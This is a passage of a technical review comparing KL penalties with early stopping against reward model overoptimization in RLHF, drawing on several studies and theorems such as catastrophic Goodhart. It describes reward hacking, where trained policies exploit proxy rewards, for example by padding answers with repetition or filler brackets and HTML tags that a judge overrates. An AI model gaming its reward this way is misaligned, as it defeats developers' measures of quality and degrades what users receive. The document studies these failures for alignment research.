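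The penalty lowers gold reward in this example, whereas in the 2022 result it left gold reward unchanged. Changing D's gold reward from −2 to about 2.1 would reproduce the 2022 pattern at a single KL. D would then be slightly better than C but still heavily overrated, both policies would have a gold reward of 0.90, and the tilt would still have the higher proxy reward. These values can't reproduce the whole curve, because the two rewards would rank the responses identically and gold reward would never fall.

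PPO is neither of these update rules. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that a version of PPO with an explicit penalty on KL from the previous policy approximates both the natural policy gradient and mirror descent. Gao and colleagues instead used clipping and Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately. Clipping could push a run off the path in the same direction as the ordinary gradient did above, because the clipping threshold is the same for a good response as for a much better one.

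A neural network also has no separate logit for each response. Its parameters are shared, so a change that makes one response more likely alters the probabilities of many others. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) offers a partial solution by applying the natural gradient to the logits and the ordinary gradient to the network that produces them, but this recovers the tilt only when the policy is a table with a separate logit for each response. Korbak and colleagues note that a given language model may be unable to represent the exact posterior. Finally, the tilt reweights every possible response, while training uses only the responses it samples. At the start, D would appear two or three times in a batch of 256 responses. A real exploit can be so improbable that it doesn't appear until the policy has moved some way towards it.

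The idealised equality also fails in a related experiment. In theory, repeatedly resetting the reference policy and steadily lowering β lead to the same optimum, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that they performed differently.

### Explaining the higher proxy reward

If every 2022 run had followed the tilt path, the proxy curves would have coincided, so at least some runs left it. The ceiling on proxy reward suggests that the unpenalised run moved further from the path, since it had the lower proxy reward at each KL. A penalised objective favours returning to the path, because any other policy at the same KL scores worse. The unpenalised objective doesn't depend on KL, so nothing corrects a departure from the path.

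This partly explains the guess, made under leogao's post, that the extra steps of penalised runs "do something weird". In the ideal case, the extra steps change nothing, because the penalised run visits the same policies more slowly. They can raise proxy reward only if the run has left that path. Once KL has levelled off, such a run can keep replacing changes that increase KL without raising proxy reward with changes that do raise it. Gao and colleagues mention the first kind, perturbations that increase KL without raising either proxy or gold reward.

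But saving wasted KL can't be the full explanation. Suppose the unpenalised run follows the tilt path except for some wasted KL, which shifts both of its curves to the right. At a given KL, the penalised run would then have more gold reward before the peak and less after it. The published gold curves overlapped on both sides, at least to the eye. For them to overlap while the penalised run had higher proxy reward throughout, its extra proxy reward must have come from responses that were no better on balance. The gradient example shows one way this can happen, but not that it happened in 2022. The published measurements can't settle whether it did, because they include neither the policies' responses nor the exact tilt.

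*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and colleagues, focuses more on how the policies behave in other situations. Hubinger and colleagues ask whether a model after RLHF still works like a text predictor conditioned on an assumption, such as that a very helpful assistant is writing, or has become an agent that pursues reward. Korbak and colleagues' result supports the first possibility for penalised training. Like the reader on the forum, Hubinger and colleagues take the gap in proxy reward as a sign that the policies differ. They consider equal gold reward not especially relevant, since two policies with the same gold reward could generalise differently. Even so, they think the most likely explanation of the 2022 result is that some form of KL regularisation is needed but its form matters little, and they count both early stopping and PPO's limit on each update as forms of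 it.

They doubt that the formal Bayesian result extends to those implicit forms. The result does extend exactly to every stopped run of a tabular policy trained with the natural gradient. Their doubt is reasonable for PPO on a neural network, and the separate proxy curves are evidence for it.

The gap in proxy reward partly shows how far apart the policies were. If two policies have equal KL from the reference, the identity for the penalised objective implies that the difference in their proxy rewards, divided by β, is the least possible KL between the lower-reward policy and the exact optimum. If the penalised run has reached that optimum, this is the KL between the two policies. In the four-response example, dividing the gap of 0.025 by β = 3.5 gives 0.007 nats, about a fifth of either policy's KL from the reference. The same calculation for the 2022 runs needs proxy rewards on the scale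 used in training, but the published curves show them after rescaling.

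## Have later experiments found the same?

No later experiment repeats the 2022 comparison exactly. Several report that a KL penalty helps, but they often compare the penalised run with the end of an unpenalised one, whereas early stopping would have kept an earlier checkpoint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gold reward in an unpenalised run rises to 1.0 and then falls to 0.2 by the last step, while a penalised run settles at 0.9. The penalised run then scores 0.7 points above the unpenalised run's last checkpoint but 0.1 below its best one.

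### Two fair comparisons

A fair test compares the penalised run with the best checkpoint of an unpenalised run, or compares the gold reward of both runs at equal KL. Developers can use the first comparison to see whether the penalty or early stopping gives the better policy. The second shows whether the penalty increases the gold reward reached at a given KL, and it works even if neither run has reached its peak gold reward.

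A developer who regularly measures gold reward on held-out prompts will stop near the best checkpoint, but one who watches only the proxy reward will train past it, because proxy reward keeps rising. A KL penalty can then look better than early stopping just because the stopping rule was poor.

Tuning can also bias the comparison, because the best score reported from several values of β is partly luck. If each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five equally good runs will score about 1.2 points too high on average. Training without the penalty should therefore get as many attempts, for instance with different learning rates or random seeds.

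The question is still open. Lambert's textbook, a standard reference, states that a larger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. This contradicts the 2022 experiment, in which a penalty did not raise gold reward at a given KL, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. Only experiments that pass one of the two fair tests can settle which claim holds more generally.

### A replication with noisy labels

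The closest replication is by Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They rebuilt the 2022 set-up with openly available models. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of language models. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, taken from AlpacaFarm, a research toolkit with a dataset of written instructions. The policy answered each of 46,000 instructions twice, and the gold model picked the better answer. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

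The main change from 2022 was label noise. The team flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the dataset because human labelers often disagree with each other about a quarter of the time. They trained each policy with PPO for 3,000 steps.

With a single 44-million-parameter reward model and noisy labels, a penalty coefficient of β = 0.2 was needed to stop gold reward from falling during training, and a penalty that strong lowered gold reward considerably. When the team searched for the coefficient that gave the most gold reward at the end of training, the best value for the single reward model was 0.01. The weakly penalised run therefore ended with more gold reward than the strongly penalised one, even though it had passed its peak. Since its best checkpoint must have been at least as good as its last, a weak penalty with well-timed early stopping would have beaten a penalty strong enough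 to prevent any decline.

This result is compatible with the 2022 finding. If all the runs share one gold frontier, the run with β = 0.2 settled well short of the peak, and a run with some coefficient between 0.01 and 0.2 might have settled at it. Averaging may have made the penalty's reduction in gold score look larger, since the single-model results combine five reward models that differ only in their random seeds. If their peaks lie at different KLs, a penalty strong enough for the worst reward model is too strong for the rest. The five did behave differently under best-of-n sampling, where the one with the highest validation loss (the worst fit to held-out comparisons) did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. Validation loss therefore did not predict how far a developer could safely optimize.

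Coste and colleagues also plotted gold reward against KL for several values of β, which allows a comparison at equal KL. They discuss where the runs end and how far gold reward declines, but not whether the curves coincide, and they make no claim about the equivalence with early stopping. They did reproduce other trends from 2022, such as the benefit of more training data for the reward model.

Their horizontal axis would complicate that comparison anyway. The plain average of sampled log-ratios is a noisy estimate of KL and can be negative, so they averaged half the squared log-ratio instead. The two quantities agree for small changes to the policy but not for large ones. If the log-ratio of whole responses is normally distributed, a true KL of K nats gives an estimate of K + K²/2. An estimate of 150, where the team cut off most plots, would correspond to a true KL of only about 16 nats.

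The estimate can also differ between two policies with the same KL. Suppose every response from one policy has a log-ratio of 4, while half the responses from another have a log-ratio of 0 and half have 8. Both policies are 4 nats from the reference policy, but the estimate is 8 for the first and 16 for the second. This alone could separate two gold curves on such a plot.

### How an ensemble made a small penalty sufficient

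The main experiments in this replication replace the single reward model with an ensemble of five. All five train on the same data, but with different random seeds, which change the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. The team tried three ways of combining the scores r₁ to r₅ into one reward:

- Mean optimization uses the average score.
- Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score.
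- Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement.

Suppose five models score two answers. They give the sound answer similar scores, but one model scores the poor answer far too high.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
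| Overrated | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 4.4 | 1.20 | 0.3 | −0.08 |

Mean optimization favours the overrated answer, while the other two objectives favour the sound one. But those two objectives don't help if all five models make the same mistake, which can easily happen when the mistake comes from their shared data.

With PPO and no KL penalty, the two conservative objectives reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of gold reward. Without the conservative objectives, the penalty had to be twenty times stronger to prevent overoptimization. When the team extended one set of runs with the small penalty to 10,000 steps, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best value. They concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping.

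Measurements of disagreement support their explanation. Under mean optimization with noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial value during training, as the policy moved towards responses to which only some of the models gave high scores. Under uncertainty-weighted optimization with λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20%.

The ensemble made the small penalty sufficient by changing the reward, so the result doesn't show that a penalty raises the gold frontier for a given reward model. The size of the ensemble's advantage is also uncertain, because the team measured it at the end of training. With noisy labels, the final policy trained with uncertainty-weighted optimization beat the final single-model policies in 63% of comparisons scored by the gold model. The single-model policies had already declined by then, some visibly. When asked for the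 closest airport to Seattle, one gave the right airport and then repeated that it was a major hub for a variety of airlines until the answer ran out of space. The ensemble's lead would probably be smaller against each single model's best checkpoint.

Comparing runs after a fixed number of steps also partly measures how quickly each policy moves. Policies moved more slowly when the reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the team doubled the training to 6,000 steps for that size. The difference between ensembles and single models became clearer with the longer training.

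### Stopped runs that still did worse

The strongest evidence against the equivalence comes from experiments in which every run stopped early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports these experiments on three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open language models, using AlpacaFarm instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, chose the better response in each training comparison and later judged the trained policies. A policy's win rate is the share of test prompts on which the judge preferred its response to the dataset's reference response.

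The team compared training without regularisation to three alternatives. The first two were KL penalties, one measured from the initial policy and the other from a reference policy that they reset during training. The third, gradient regularisation, has no KL term and instead penalises the squared size of the gradient of the expected proxy reward. This steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly.

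| Win rate on AlpacaFarm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Training with the KL penalty beat unpenalised training by 4.1, 5.9 and 8.6 points, even though both used early stopping. If β only selected a point on a frontier shared by both methods, a well-chosen checkpoint from the unpenalised run should have done about as well.

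Tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. The team tried five values of β for the two smaller models, but only two for the 3B model, where the gap was largest. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each method by testing three values on the 1.5B model, so the unpenalised runs were tuned to some extent too.

The stopping signal is a more serious concern, because the paper calls it the "training winrate" without defining the term. If it means GPT-4.1 Nano's judgement of responses produced during training, the signal was close to gold reward and the comparison is fair. If it means a win rate according to the reward model, the unpenalised runs probably stopped too late.

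The result for the smallest model is suspicious in this respect, because its unpenalised run finished with exactly the same win rate as the initial policy. If the reward model is better than chance at ranking responses to the same prompt, gold reward should rise at first, so an early enough checkpoint should have shown at least a small gain. Perhaps the stopping rule selected a checkpoint from after the decline, or gold reward peaked and fell between two evaluations. In either case, a better search might have found a better unpenalised policy.

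It is also possible that the unpenalised run really did have a lower frontier. Instead of the PPO used in 2022, the team used a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average. They made only one update per batch of samples. PPO's clipping, which restrained even the unpenalised runs in 2022, has no effect on a single update. Without clipping, a run may move further from the ideal path, leaving more for a KL penalty to correct.

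The paper reports no KL values for the AlpacaFarm runs, so we can't use an equal-KL comparison to decide between these explanations. Stopping times would help, but the published ones cover only the 1.5B runs with some form of regularisation. For that size, the team repeated the whole process three times, from the initial fine-tuning to the choice of β. The penalised runs stopped after 29.9, 41.1 and 19.8 minutes, with win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. These win rates vary by more than the 5.9-point gap in the table, though much of the variation presumably comes from differences in the reward models and initial policies. Comparing each penalised run with the unpenalised run from the same repetition would remove that variation, but the list of stopping times and win rates omits the unpenalised runs.

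Gradient regularization did best at all three model sizes. It beat the KL penalty by only 1.6 points for both the 0.5B and 1.5B models, and by 6.4 points for the 3B model. It used a higher learning rate than the other methods, 5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁶, because that value worked best in tuning.

These experiments give good reason to doubt that the equivalence holds for every training algorithm. They are weaker evidence about PPO and would be much more convincing with a clear explanation of the stopping rule.

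### Mathematics with a weak judge

The same paper includes experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The gold measure was accuracy on the test problems. The policies were instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, each trained with one of two rewards.

The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for following the required format. In the other version, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model replaced the correctness rule. Given the right answer, it scored each response from 1 to 5, and the team rescaled the scores to the same range of 0 to 2.

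| Accuracy on GSM8K | Rule-based, 0.5B | Rule-based, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The figures for the 0.5B model are averages over three random seeds. The team used β = 0.05 without tuning it, and the paper doesn't mention early stopping in these experiments.

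The KL penalty made the biggest difference for the 1.5B model with a judge, where it raised accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. But early stopping could have achieved most of this gain. The model solved 37.5% of the problems before training, so stopping at step zero would have recovered 35.6 of the 53.6 points. The penalty's advantage over early stopping is at most 18 points, and would be smaller if accuracy improved early in the unpenalised run.

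An early improvement is likely, because the paper reports that the 0.5B model's accuracy without regularisation peaked early while the judge's score kept climbing. The policy had begun to fill its responses with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. The KL penalty's final lead for this model was only 3.5 points, about one and a half times its standard error. That is too small to distinguish reliably from zero with three seeds, and the unpenalised run's early peak could have been higher than the penalised run's final accuracy.

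With the rule-based reward, the KL penalty lowered the 0.5B model's accuracy by 7.9 points, much more than the variation between seeds. The rule is hard to exploit, so accuracy can keep improving far from the initial policy. The 0.5B model started at 3% accuracy, and the penalty stopped its improvement too soon by holding it close to that starting point. The penalty made almost no difference for the 1.5B model, which started at 37.5%.

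All four results are consistent with the 2022 finding. When the policy can exploit the reward, the unpenalised run goes past the peak in gold reward, so a penalty that stops it sooner helps. With a reliable reward, gold reward is still rising, so the same penalty hurts. These experiments show how much the stopping point matters, but not whether the penalty improves the policy at a given KL.

The paper also tracks the accuracy of a 1.5B model as it trains with a rule-based reward on MATH, a set of harder problems. This experiment compares gradient regularization with no regularization. It has no KL-penalized run, but it allows a best-checkpoint comparison. The team sorted the test problems into five groups by the initial model's accuracy on similar problems and measured accuracy on each group every 250 steps.

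| Step, without regularisation | Group starting at 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.7% | 31.9% | 49.1% | 68.0% | 83.0% |
| 250 | 15.2% | 39.0% | 57.7% | 76.2% | 87.0% |
| 500 | 14.9% | 38.5% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| 750 | 13.9% | 36.7% | 55.8% | 74.3% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 14.3% | 37.6% | 56.2% | 73.9% | 87.9% |

Averaged equally over the five groups, accuracy peaks at 55.1% at step 500 and ends at 54.0%. With gradient regularization, the same average ends at 56.5%. Stopping at step 500 would have recovered 1.1 points of the 2.5-point difference. The other 1.4 points would be a gain over the best of these checkpoints, but a small one from a single pair of runs.

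The table also shows that no single stopping point was best for every group of problems. Accuracy on the hardest problems peaked at step 250, while accuracy on the easiest was higher at step 500.

### Sweeps and checkpoints on the same plot

A fair comparison at equal KL needs both the final and the intermediate checkpoints of runs with different β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) plots both, but its experiments use a different kind of training, in which β has a different role.

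Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It treats the policy as an exponential tilt, so the reward of a response is β times its log-ratio, plus a constant for the prompt. Substituting this into the usual reward model loss cancels the constant and gives a loss on the policy itself:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response ] ).

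Here β sets how far apart the two log-ratios must be for a given preference. For a one-point difference in reward, they must differ by 10 when β = 0.1 and by 20 when β = 0.05. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference policy, as it does in reinforcement learning.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarisation data. They used seven values of β and three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC). IPO pushes the difference towards a fixed target, while SLiC stops pushing once the difference is large enough. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summary to the one in the dataset. One set of plots shows the policies after a full pass through the data, and another adds four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints from each run.

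In both sets of plots, win rates rise with KL and then fall. With a small β, the win rate often peaked after only a quarter of the data and declined as KL kept growing. A developer could therefore avoid the decline by using a larger β or stopping earlier, as we would expect if a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

The team fitted the win rates with a formula that Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning:

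R(d) = d × ( a − b × log d ),

where d is the square root of KL, and a and b are fitted constants. It fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL, although a quadratic curve in d did about equally well. A good fit by one curve to both end points and checkpoints is what the equivalence predicts. But the team did not report whether end points lay systematically above or below checkpoints at the same KL. A modest benefit from a larger β could hide in the scatter around the curve.

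This evidence applies only partly to an explicit KL penalty. There is no unpenalised run, because setting β to zero makes the DPO loss constant. The loss also fails to restrain the policy on responses that the data don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between the first two. The loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two therefore gets the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to the third response, which appears in no comparison, and splits the rest equally. An explicit KL penalty would penalise that shift.

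At the same β, IPO generally ended at a lower KL than the other losses and overoptimized less, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline with it. Because IPO's KL was lower, these results alone don't show that it has a better frontier. In a test with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, correcting for length did change the frontier, but it lowered win rates at low KL and didn't prevent overoptimization.

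A strong constraint also changed what the policies learned. Among the policies Rafailov and colleagues compared, those with a smaller KL relied more on length, in that the length of a response explained more of the variation in its log-ratio. They suggest that a policy that can change only a little learns the simplest patterns in the data first. If so, the responses that a strong constraint allows are not necessarily the ones people most want.

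### Results from image generators

Researchers who fine-tune image generators also choose between penalties and early stopping. Their models are mostly diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many small steps. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treated each step as an action and used a clipped policy gradient similar to PPO to maximize expected reward without a KL term. They chose not to study overoptimization and recommended it for future work, so their high rewards show that the algorithm optimizes effectively but don't show that a penalty is unnecessary.

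In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion by following the gradient of the reward back through the steps that produce an image. When they rewarded aesthetic quality, images improved at first, but the model eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. They tried both KL regularisation and early stopping as remedies, and found that a third method worked better than either.

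That method relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W₀ of a layer unchanged and trains a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices B and A. After training, the team multiplied the correction by a number s between 0 and 1:

output = W₀x + s × BAx.

Setting s to 0 restores the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully trained one. As s increased from 0 to 1, the images changed smoothly from the original model's to the trained model's. A developer can try many values of s without further training, whereas each new β needs another training run.

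The scaled models lie on a straight line between the initial and final weights, while checkpoints follow the path of training. The two routes can pass through different policies, so one can give better images than the other at a similar distance from the original model. Clark and colleagues ranked LoRA scaling first in their main discussion but did not rank KL regularisation against early stopping. Their result suggests that developers can improve on both, but it does not test whether the 2022 equivalence holds for images.

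## Does overoptimization depend only on the distance travelled?

In the 2022 PPO runs against a fixed reward model, a policy's KL from the reference policy predicts its gold reward well. The gold curves overlap, which suggests that β affects gold reward only by determining how far the policy moves. But KL alone no longer predicts gold reward once the comparison includes another optimisation method, and it doesn't explain why the responses get worse.

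### The fitted curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward R as a function of the distance d, the square root of KL. They used one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × ( a − b × log d )

best-of-n: R(d) = d × ( a − b × d )

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward rises, and b sets how soon it starts to fall.

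The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it on n up to 60,000, where it predicted gold reward well. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training. The team kept it because the alternatives they tried fit the data or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b × log d − b, so the peak is at

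d = exp( a/b − 1 ), with gold reward b × d.

For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b × d, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b), with gold reward a²/(4b).

In an invented example, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 for reinforcement learning, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.12 for best-of-n.

| KL (nats) | Distance d | Gold reward, reinforcement learning | Gold reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 0.52 | 0.75 (peak) |
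| 10 | 3.16 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.70 | out of reach |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.74 (peak) | out of reach |
| 100 | 10 | 0.70 | out of reach |

If a penalty leaves a and b unchanged, β only determines which row of the reinforcement learning column training settles at. A strong penalty might settle at 25 nats with a gold reward of 0.70, a weaker one at 54.6 nats with 0.74, and a still weaker one at 100 nats with 0.70. An unpenalised run passes through all three rows, and a developer can stop it at any of them.

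A gold reward above 0.74 requires a different a or b. In the 2022 experiments, larger reward models had a smaller b for reinforcement learning, while a single value of a fitted every size. b strongly affects the peak because it appears in an exponent. In the example, lowering b from 0.10 to 0.09 moves the peak from 55 to 106 nats and raises its gold reward from 0.74 to 0.93.

### Runs that agree at equal KL

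The overlap between penalised and unpenalised runs supports using KL to measure how far optimisation has gone. Penalised runs took more training steps to reach the same KL and gold reward, so KL was a better predictor of gold reward than the number of steps.

Gao and colleagues also compared policy sizes, training policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy had a lower KL at any given step, so step count would again have been a worse guide to overoptimization than KL. The team had thought a larger policy might overoptimize much sooner. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave similar results, although two policy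 sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Each of these comparisons holds the reward model fixed. When the reward model changes, b changes and the peak moves, so the distance at which overoptimization begins depends on the reward model.

### Best-of-n sampling needs far less KL

The KL of best-of-n sampling has a short derivation. Rank the reference policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward, and let u be the fraction of them that a given response beats. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1), so its log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) × log u. Under that density log u averages −1/n, which gives

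KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the initial policy is 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If a prompt has two equally likely responses, best-of-n sampling can move at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each response is so rare that n draws almost never include the same one twice. That is plausible for long answers and moderate n, but not for one-word answers.

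Even with this formula, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and more KL before gold reward began to fall. In the invented example, best-of-n first reaches a gold reward of 0.70 at 3.4 nats and reinforcement learning at about 25. The formula never underestimates the KL of best-of-n, so correcting it could only widen the difference.

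Part of the explanation is that best-of-n always samples from the reference policy, whereas each PPO update starts from the policy produced by the previous update, so changes unrelated to reward can accumulate. Suppose the reference policy opens its answers with one of eight equally good greetings, chosen uniformly at random. A policy that always uses the same one has a KL divergence from the reference policy of log 8, or about 2.1 nats, with no change in proxy or gold reward.

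In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) measured how much KL such changes might waste. The exponential tilt achieves the highest possible reward at each KL, and they estimated that limit by reweighting samples from the base model. On a safety dataset and on Reddit summaries, best-of-n came close to the limit, while PPO and GRPO checkpoints fell well short. The comparison covers only modest distances, because an estimate from a thousand samples can't show a KL above log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

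If reinforcement learning differed from best-of-n only by using extra KL that didn't raise proxy reward, the two methods would have the same gold reward at equal proxy reward. In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), their gold rewards were much closer at equal proxy reward than at equal KL. But reinforcement learning had lower gold reward at first and a higher peak later, so it must also have favoured somewhat different responses.

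### Distance as a gauge and distance as a cause

PPO runs with different penalties had the same gold reward at the same KL, even though their proxy rewards differed. But when PPO and best-of-n were compared at equal proxy reward, their gold rewards were roughly equal even though one's KL was several times the other's. So neither KL nor proxy reward alone determines gold reward.

Gold reward depends on which responses the policy gives and how good they are. When training always shifts probability between responses in the same order, KL measures how far that shift has gone. The 2022 overlap between runs with and without the penalty therefore shows that the penalty didn't change which responses gained probability in a way that measurably affected gold reward. It doesn't show that distance from the initial policy itself makes a policy worse.

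In the earlier example with four responses, the reward model badly overrates D, the worst of the four. Tilting the reference policy towards the reward model's scores with strength 1.5 gives a policy that produces D 42% of the time. That policy is 1.61 nats from the reference policy and has a gold reward of 0.09, compared with 0.66 before training. A policy that always gives C, the best response, is slightly further away, at 1.66 nats, but has a gold reward of 2.

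If the harm comes from errors in the reward, correcting them should make distance harmless. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a result consistent with this. With an ordinary reward model, training with a KL penalty gave a much better policy than training without one. After the team fine-tuned the reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses, training without the penalty did better. This comparison of trained policies shows that a KL penalty can help or hurt depending on the reward, but it doesn't test early stopping.

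Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. They warn that some changes increase KL without affecting reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially and add little KL. For example, raising the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only 0.08 nats of KL. If the reward model scores that response highly enough, this change alone can dominate the average proxy reward.

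### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no distance

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this possibility into a theorem. They write proxy reward as true utility plus an error:

proxy reward = V + X,

where V is how good the response really is and X is the reward model's mistake. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential exp(−cx) with c above zero. It is light-tailed otherwise, as the normal distribution is.

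If the reference policy's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes at a KL as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs it. Pick a high threshold m, raise the total probability of responses scoring above m to c/m for some constant c, and scale down the rest. These responses score at least m, so they add at least about c to the average. The KL is roughly

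(c/m) × log( (c/m) / p ),

where p is the probability of exceeding m under the reference policy. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than m, so the KL shrinks to zero as m rises.

The table works this out for c = 1, with one heavy tail and one light tail.

| Threshold m | New probability of exceeding m | KL if p = 1/m³ (heavy) | KL if p = exp(−m) (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
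| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

In each row the change adds about 1.5 points of proxy reward in the heavy-tailed case and 1 point in the light-tailed case. With the heavy tail, the KL needed for this gain goes to zero, even when a larger c makes the gain bigger. No value of β can prevent this. The exponential tilt doesn't exist for a heavy-tailed reward, because its normalising sum is infinite, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

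Kwa and colleagues show that if true utility V is itself light-tailed, its average under such a policy must approach the reference policy's average as KL goes to zero. They call very high proxy reward with no improvement in utility *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The same reasoning lets KL serve as a safety limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if a reward has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance v, no policy can raise its average by more than √(2v × KL). Applied to the negative of gold reward, the bound limits how far gold reward can fall. With v = 1, it can fall by at most 0.2 points at 0.02 nats, 3.5 points at 6 nats and 10 points at 50 nats. A very small KL therefore guarantees that little harm has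 been done, but the bound is too loose to be useful at the KL distances common in reinforcement learning.

### Light-tailed, independent error

Kwa and colleagues prove nearly the opposite for light-tailed error. If the true utility V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true utility of the best penalised policy grows without limit as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

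This is because the exponential tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(t × (V + X)), which equals exp(t × V) × exp(t × X). When V and X are independent, the factor for X cancels out of the distribution of V, so at a given tilt strength, true utility is exactly what it would be with a perfect reward model. The error only adds KL that doesn't improve true utility. If V and X are normal with equal variances, this is half of the total KL.

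Independence is a strong assumption, and the obvious ways of weakening it fail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of utility. Utility is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 for responses with utility between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from responses in that middle range with large errors. The average utility of the highest-scoring responses approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because within that range a better response needs a smaller error to reach the same score. With either limit, utility stops improving however hard one selects.

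The theorems about heavy and light tails also have versions without KL, in which the optimiser keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average utility can grow without limit if the error is independent and light-tailed (under slightly stricter conditions), but it returns to the reference policy's average if the error is sufficiently heavy-tailed. Replacing KL with another measure of distance would not prevent this heavy-tailed failure for this kind of selection.

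A simulation of best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536, was consistent with this. Utility kept rising with normal error. With most of the heavy-tailed errors tested, it rose at first but began to decline at an n between about 100 and 1,000. With the heaviest-tailed error, a Lévy distribution, it never rose noticeably above zero.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

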